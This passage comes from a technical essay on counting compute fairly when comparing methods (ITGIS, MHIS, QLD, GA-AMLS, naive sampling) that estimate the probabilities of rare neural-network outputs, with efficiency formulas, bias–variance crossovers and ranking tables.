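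This arithmetic assumes that the explanation is correct, which the principle does not require the estimator to check. In a version that did, the Alignment Research Center would multiply the permitted running time by the number of weights in the network, though it doubts that this would be feasible in practice. For a network with a billion weights, the estimator would then be allowed the time for a billion times N forward passes to match N samples.

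Random MLPs have no learned structure to explain, so Wu and colleagues had no search for an explanation to include in their compute count. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure how much compute such a search would take. ARC expects trained networks to need some form of advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, updated at every training step, but has not yet developed an algorithm for this.

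Critics have focused on that gap. One commenter on ARC's progress argued that the current methods rely on nearly normal activations, which trained deep networks lack, and that ARC should work on this problem sooner instead of moving on to other random networks.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. An entrant in a public competition on random MLPs of width 256 and depth 32 reported that a related method did worse than sampling. This fits the conjecture by Wu and colleagues that their method's error grows as the number of layers to the power K. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. Under that conjecture, going from 4 layers to 32 at K = 3 would multiply the error by 512, and the compute of the faster version would also grow several times more than that of sampling. Together, these increases would far outweigh the 10- to 100-fold advantage at four layers. Whether another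 sample-free method could match sampling in very deep networks is an open problem.

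## Testing whether the winner depends on the convention

Changing what an evaluator counts can change the compute recorded for one estimate by 15% or by a factor of 256. Whether that changes a ranking depends on how quickly each method's error falls as its budget grows. A simple formula gives this rate for naive Monte Carlo and importance sampling, but it does not work for QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS, because part of their error stays the same however large the budget.

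### From a cost factor to an error factor

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Suppose that each draw has variance σ² and cost c. A budget B pays for B/c draws, so

variance of the estimate = σ²c/B, and efficiency = 1/(σ²c).

Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, credit this measure to a 1964 book by Hammersley and Handscomb. Hammersley and Morton had stated it in 1956 and noted that, as a consequence, reducing the standard error by a factor of k takes k² times as much work. Glynn (1994), in *Efficiency Improvement Techniques*, describes the same trade-off between lower variance and more computing time per observation. An importance sampler that cuts the variance by a factor of 1,000 and triples the computing time per draw is still 333 times as efficient as naive sampling.

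If a convention multiplies the compute counted per draw by k, a fixed budget allows 1/k as many draws, and the standard error rises by a factor of √k.

| What the evaluator decides to count | Cost factor | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in for MHIS | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Backward passes for ITGIS | 3 | 1.7 |
| A full-length temperature search for ITGIS, shared by 256 targets | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Both backward passes and the search for ITGIS | 13.5 | 3.7 |
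| A separate naive run for each of 256 targets, instead of one for all | 256 | 16 |

An error factor of 1.7 is small on a benchmark whose targets span a factor of 10,000, so conventions with smaller effects should change the winner only in close contests. One such contest is between ITGIS and MHIS on the two-layer model, where each has the lower loss on four of the eight distributions. MHIS has a clearer lead on the four-layer model, but about half of that lead comes from a single distribution, "icl", so the result is less secure than the averages suggest.

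This formula can't correct the published losses, though. For small relative errors, the Itakura–Saito loss is about half the squared relative error, so tripling the compute per sample would triple the loss at a fixed budget. The benchmark's losses are far too large for that approximation to hold.

The formula can also miss an important change when a sampler finds few hits. Suppose that all hits have equal weight and a new convention cuts the number of draws to a third. If the expected number of hits falls from 30 to 10, the standard error rises from 18% to 32%, and the sampler will still almost certainly find at least one hit. If it falls from 3 to 1, the standard error rises by the same factor, but the chance of finding no hits rises from 5% to 37%. Under a loss that penalizes zeros heavily, the drop from 3 to 1 matters much more. Glynn and Whitt's supporting theorem concerns large budgets,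 and they remark that the efficiency at a particular budget can seldom be calculated. ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens, so the benchmark's budget is not large in the theorem's sense for those tokens.

### When more budget stops helping

For a biased estimator with n draws,

mean squared error = bias² + σ²/n.

More draws reduce only the last term, the variance. The bias comes from the method's assumptions, such as QLD's assumption that its two parts are independent. A method can therefore score very well on variance times cost and still converge to the wrong value.

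Bias can still be worth accepting on a small budget. *Biased control-variate estimation* makes this point about a technique that replaces an exact average with an approximate one: at finite sample sizes, the bias may matter less than the variance it saves. Write b for the bias of one method, σ_b² and c_b for its variance and cost per draw, and σ_u² and c_u for those of an unbiased rival. Their errors are equal at the budget

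B* = (σ_u²c_u − σ_b²c_b)/b².

If B* is positive, the biased method is better at budgets below B* and the unbiased method is better above it. For example, naive Monte Carlo needs four expected hits, or four million inputs at p = 10⁻⁶, to match a method with negligible variance whose estimate is always 50% too high. The counting convention changes where this crossover falls, so a ranking of a biased method against an unbiased one means little unless the budget is stated.

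QLD's error has a part that more samples remove and a part that they don't. Wu and Hilton separate the two with a simplified example, in which a and b are single numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The model outputs the target when

αa + √(1 − α²)·b > T

for some high threshold T, where α sets how much of the work a does. The probability of this is roughly exp(−T²/2). Among n samples, the largest a and the largest b are each about √(2 ln n). QLD can pair them even if they came from different inputs, so its best pair reaches about (α + √(1 − α²))·√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to T gives the number of samples QLD needs before it finds any winning pair:

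n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

| How a and b share the work | Samples needed | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻⁷ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly (a + b) | p^(−1/2) | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Unevenly (a + 2b) | p^(−5/9) | 600 | 7,700 | 100,000 |
| Not at all (a alone) | p^(−1) | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

With 65,536 samples, the uneven split in the table is good enough down to about p = 2 × 10⁻⁹. There is a real risk of a worse split, because a covers one dimension of the activation and b covers the other 511. If b counted ten times as much as a, the same number of samples would be good enough only down to about p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

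Extra samples fix an uneven split but don't reduce the dependence between a and b. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, it improved and then levelled off, still worse than the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting it. They give no figures for this plateau, and they measured it before Parulekar and Liu corrected the search for the shortest vector. Changing the direction changes how dependent a and b are, so the corrected method may well level off at a lower loss.

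Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs also suggest that the error is mostly bias. QLD's estimates for a given token typically varied by at most 10% between runs, while the standard deviation of its errors across tokens was a factor of 4 to 63. But the variation between runs may understate sampling error. If the five runs for each token shared one set of activations, comparing them could not reveal any error due to the particular inputs drawn.

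GA-AMLS may be using far more compute than it needs. Variation between runs accounts for at most 1.2% of the variance of its errors, so if cutting the compute to a tenth made that variation ten times larger, the standard deviation of the errors would rise by only about 5%. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the margin's correlation with its earlier values decayed with a characteristic time of 9 to 13 steps out of 900. This suggests that fewer steps might be enough, although the margin can settle before the whole activation does. A tenfold cut would still leave GA-AMLS with about four times the compute of ITGIS and 80 times that of QLD at 256 targets, and it is only a conjecture that its accuracy would hold up.

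### Raising one budget or cutting the other

An evaluator can give QLD as much compute as ITGIS at 256 targets by raising QLD to between 440,000 and 1.3 million inputs, depending on whether backward passes count. ITGIS should still be ahead on the fitted losses because of QLD's plateau, at least with the original QLD code.

Limiting ITGIS to QLD's compute is a harsher test. The table shows how many inputs ITGIS could then process for each target on the two-layer model, in its usual batches of 256.

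| How the evaluator counts | Inputs allowed, 1 target | Batches | Inputs allowed, 256 targets | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 65,536 | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| FLOPs, forward passes only for ITGIS | 75,000 | 293 | 9,800 | 38 |
| FLOPs, with backward passes | 25,000 | 98 | 3,300 | 13 |

ITGIS starts with every score at zero, so its first batch is sampled from the original distribution. If an evaluator counts model calls, divides QLD's calls among 256 targets and leaves ITGIS's batch size unchanged, ITGIS gets only that first batch. It is then naive Monte Carlo with 256 inputs and will almost certainly lose to QLD. Smaller batches would let ITGIS adapt a little, but its gradients would be very noisy.

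Neither paper reports a run of ITGIS with 13 batches, and the outcome is hard to predict. ITGIS averages its gradients over roughly the last ten batches, so it could move towards the target but would have few batches left in which to benefit. To fall behind QLD, it would have to lose 29% of its lead over the constant for the one-layer model, 44% for the two-layer model and 34% for the four-layer model. That seems quite possible for a twentyfold cut.

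The experiment should take little compute. ITGIS calculates a separate estimate from each batch and averages them, so an evaluator who saves the estimates can get the result of a shorter run by averaging only the first 13 or the first 38. Running 13 batches from scratch for all 1,951 two-layer targets would take about two hours at the published speed. The temperature might need retuning, because a sampler with few batches may do better if it moves towards the target faster.

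Whether to raise or cut the budget should depend on how much compute the user will have. The lower budget is more relevant for screening hundreds of tokens quickly, and the higher one for getting the best available estimate for one dangerous event. QLD's bias puts it at the greatest disadvantage at the higher budget.

### The least favourable convention

An evaluator can often avoid arguing over conventions by checking whether they matter:

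1. List all the work, including burn-in, backward passes, fitting, tuning and any use of reference probabilities.
2. Price it in both FLOPs and seconds, because the two can give different answers, as they do for GA-AMLS and for cumulant propagation.
3. Fix the number of targets and the range of their probabilities.
4. Plot each method's error against its cost at several budgets. A curve that has gone flat shows a bias that more compute will not remove.
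5. To test a claim that one method beats another, count everything that could reasonably be charged to the supposed winner and as little as possible for its rival. If the winner still wins at equal cost, the claim does not depend on the convention.

Parulekar and Liu's choice of a rule for moving GA-AMLS's activations passes this test. The plain random walk took 1,500 steps per round and the rule with a drift took 750, yet the random walk's best version still had about twice the loss (a median of 2.1 times, with the middle half of cases between 1.9 and 2.9). A step takes almost the same compute under either rule, because the gradient used for the drift needs a few thousand operations, while the unembedding multiplication, which both rules perform at every step, needs about 50 million. The random walk therefore had nearly twice the compute, and the conclusion would be in doubt only if a step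 with a gradient took more than twice the compute of a plain step. The comparison could still depend on how many versions of each rule Parulekar and Liu tried, because it uses only the best version of each.

The rejection of the more elaborate rule depends on the convention for counting compute, because that rule used the same 750 steps but did more arithmetic in each. An evaluator who counted only steps might not have rejected it.

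A few published rankings pass this test without new runs because the winner had the smaller budget. ITGIS beat MHIS on the one-layer model, although MHIS processed 50% more inputs. On raw outputs at α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS at every model size with about a hundredth of the compute, even when counting all of QLD's forward passes toward a single target.

The compute convention is very unlikely to reverse QLD's lead over ITGIS on raw outputs at α = 1.5, though the penalty for zeros or better temperatures might. The count least favourable to QLD assumes one target and assigns no compute to backward passes or tuning. Under that count, QLD uses 15% more compute than ITGIS. Giving ITGIS 15% more inputs would reduce its standard error by about 7%, but to catch up, ITGIS would have to cut its loss to less than a third of its current value for the one-layer model, and by more for the other sizes.

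The range of targets can also decide which method ranks higher. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS and QLD have nearly the same average loss on the two-layer model, but QLD does better on common targets and GA-AMLS does better on rare ones. For targets with reference probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD's loss is 15 and GA-AMLS's is 89. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in all four rarer bands that Parulekar and Liu report. The four-layer model shows the same pattern. When they drop the targets with the least reliable reference probabilities, which are also the rarest, GA-AMLS no longer clearly leads QLD overall.

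### A budget statement

The form below lists what a reader needs to recount a comparison's compute under another convention. The ITGIS and QLD columns are an example for the two-layer model with 256 targets on one distribution. An evaluator comparing other methods would replace those columns.

| Entry | ITGIS | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| Range of target probabilities | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Forward passes shared by all targets | None | 65,536 |
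| Forward passes for each target, including discarded ones | 65,536 | None |
| Backward passes for each target, and their price | 65,536, at two forward passes each | None |
| Fitting for each target | Rebuilding the sampling distribution; FLOPs not reported | 3.3 × 10¹² FLOPs |
| Tuning | 9 temperatures on 100 tokens; inputs per run not reported | No temperature; direction chosen after trying several |
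| Reference probabilities used to change the estimates | In the original comparison, yes; in the later one, no | In the original comparison, yes; in the later one, no |
| FLOPs per target without tuning, for 1 target and for 256 | 6.9 × 10¹³ and 6.9 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹³ and 3.4 × 10¹² |
| Seconds per target | 72 | 1.33, plus a share of the forward passes |
| Budgets at which the error is known | 65,536 inputs | 65,536 inputs; a plateau above that, without figures |

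Most of these entries take one line. The last takes the most work to fill in, but it would also settle the most disputes.

### Pairwise rankings

In the table below, "measured" means a published run supports the ranking, "computed" means the ranking follows by arithmetic from published figures, sometimes with assumptions about how the targets are spread, and "untested" means neither. Equal compute means equal FLOPs, including backward passes. Tuning is counted only in the last row. Losses are "fitted" if they use the curve fitted to the reference probabilities and "raw" otherwise.

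| Comparison | As published | Equal compute, one target | Equal compute, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS, 1 layer, fitted | ITGIS (measured) | ITGIS (computed) | ITGIS (computed) |
| ITGIS and MHIS, 2 layers, fitted | MHIS, by 2.5% (measured) | Untested | Untested |
| ITGIS and MHIS, 4 layers, fitted | MHIS (measured) | Untested | Untested |
| ITGIS and QLD, fitted, raising QLD's budget | ITGIS (measured) | ITGIS (measured, before the code fix) | ITGIS (measured, before the code fix) |
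| ITGIS and QLD, fitted, cutting ITGIS's budget | ITGIS (measured) | Untested | Untested |
| ITGIS and QLD, raw, α = 1.5 | QLD (measured) | QLD (computed) | QLD (computed) |
| GA-AMLS and QLD, raw, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, barely at 2 layers (measured) | Untested | Untested |
| GA-AMLS and QLD, raw, α = 2 | QLD (measured) | QLD (computed) | QLD (computed) |
| Naive sampling and ITGIS, fitted | ITGIS (measured against a constant) | ITGIS; naive if a full temperature search counts (computed) | Naive (computed) |
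| Naive sampling and QLD, fitted | QLD (measured against a constant) | QLD (computed) | Naive; QLD if a program stores the logits (computed) |
| Naive sampling and GA-AMLS | Untested | Naive at p = 10⁻⁶ and above (computed) | Naive at p = 10⁻⁸ and above (computed) |
| Naive sampling and an altered model, generated answers | Altered model, 10 to 20 times fewer samples (measured) | Altered model, by 1.5 times with its search counted (computed) | Altered model, by 6.5 times for 313 requests (computed) |
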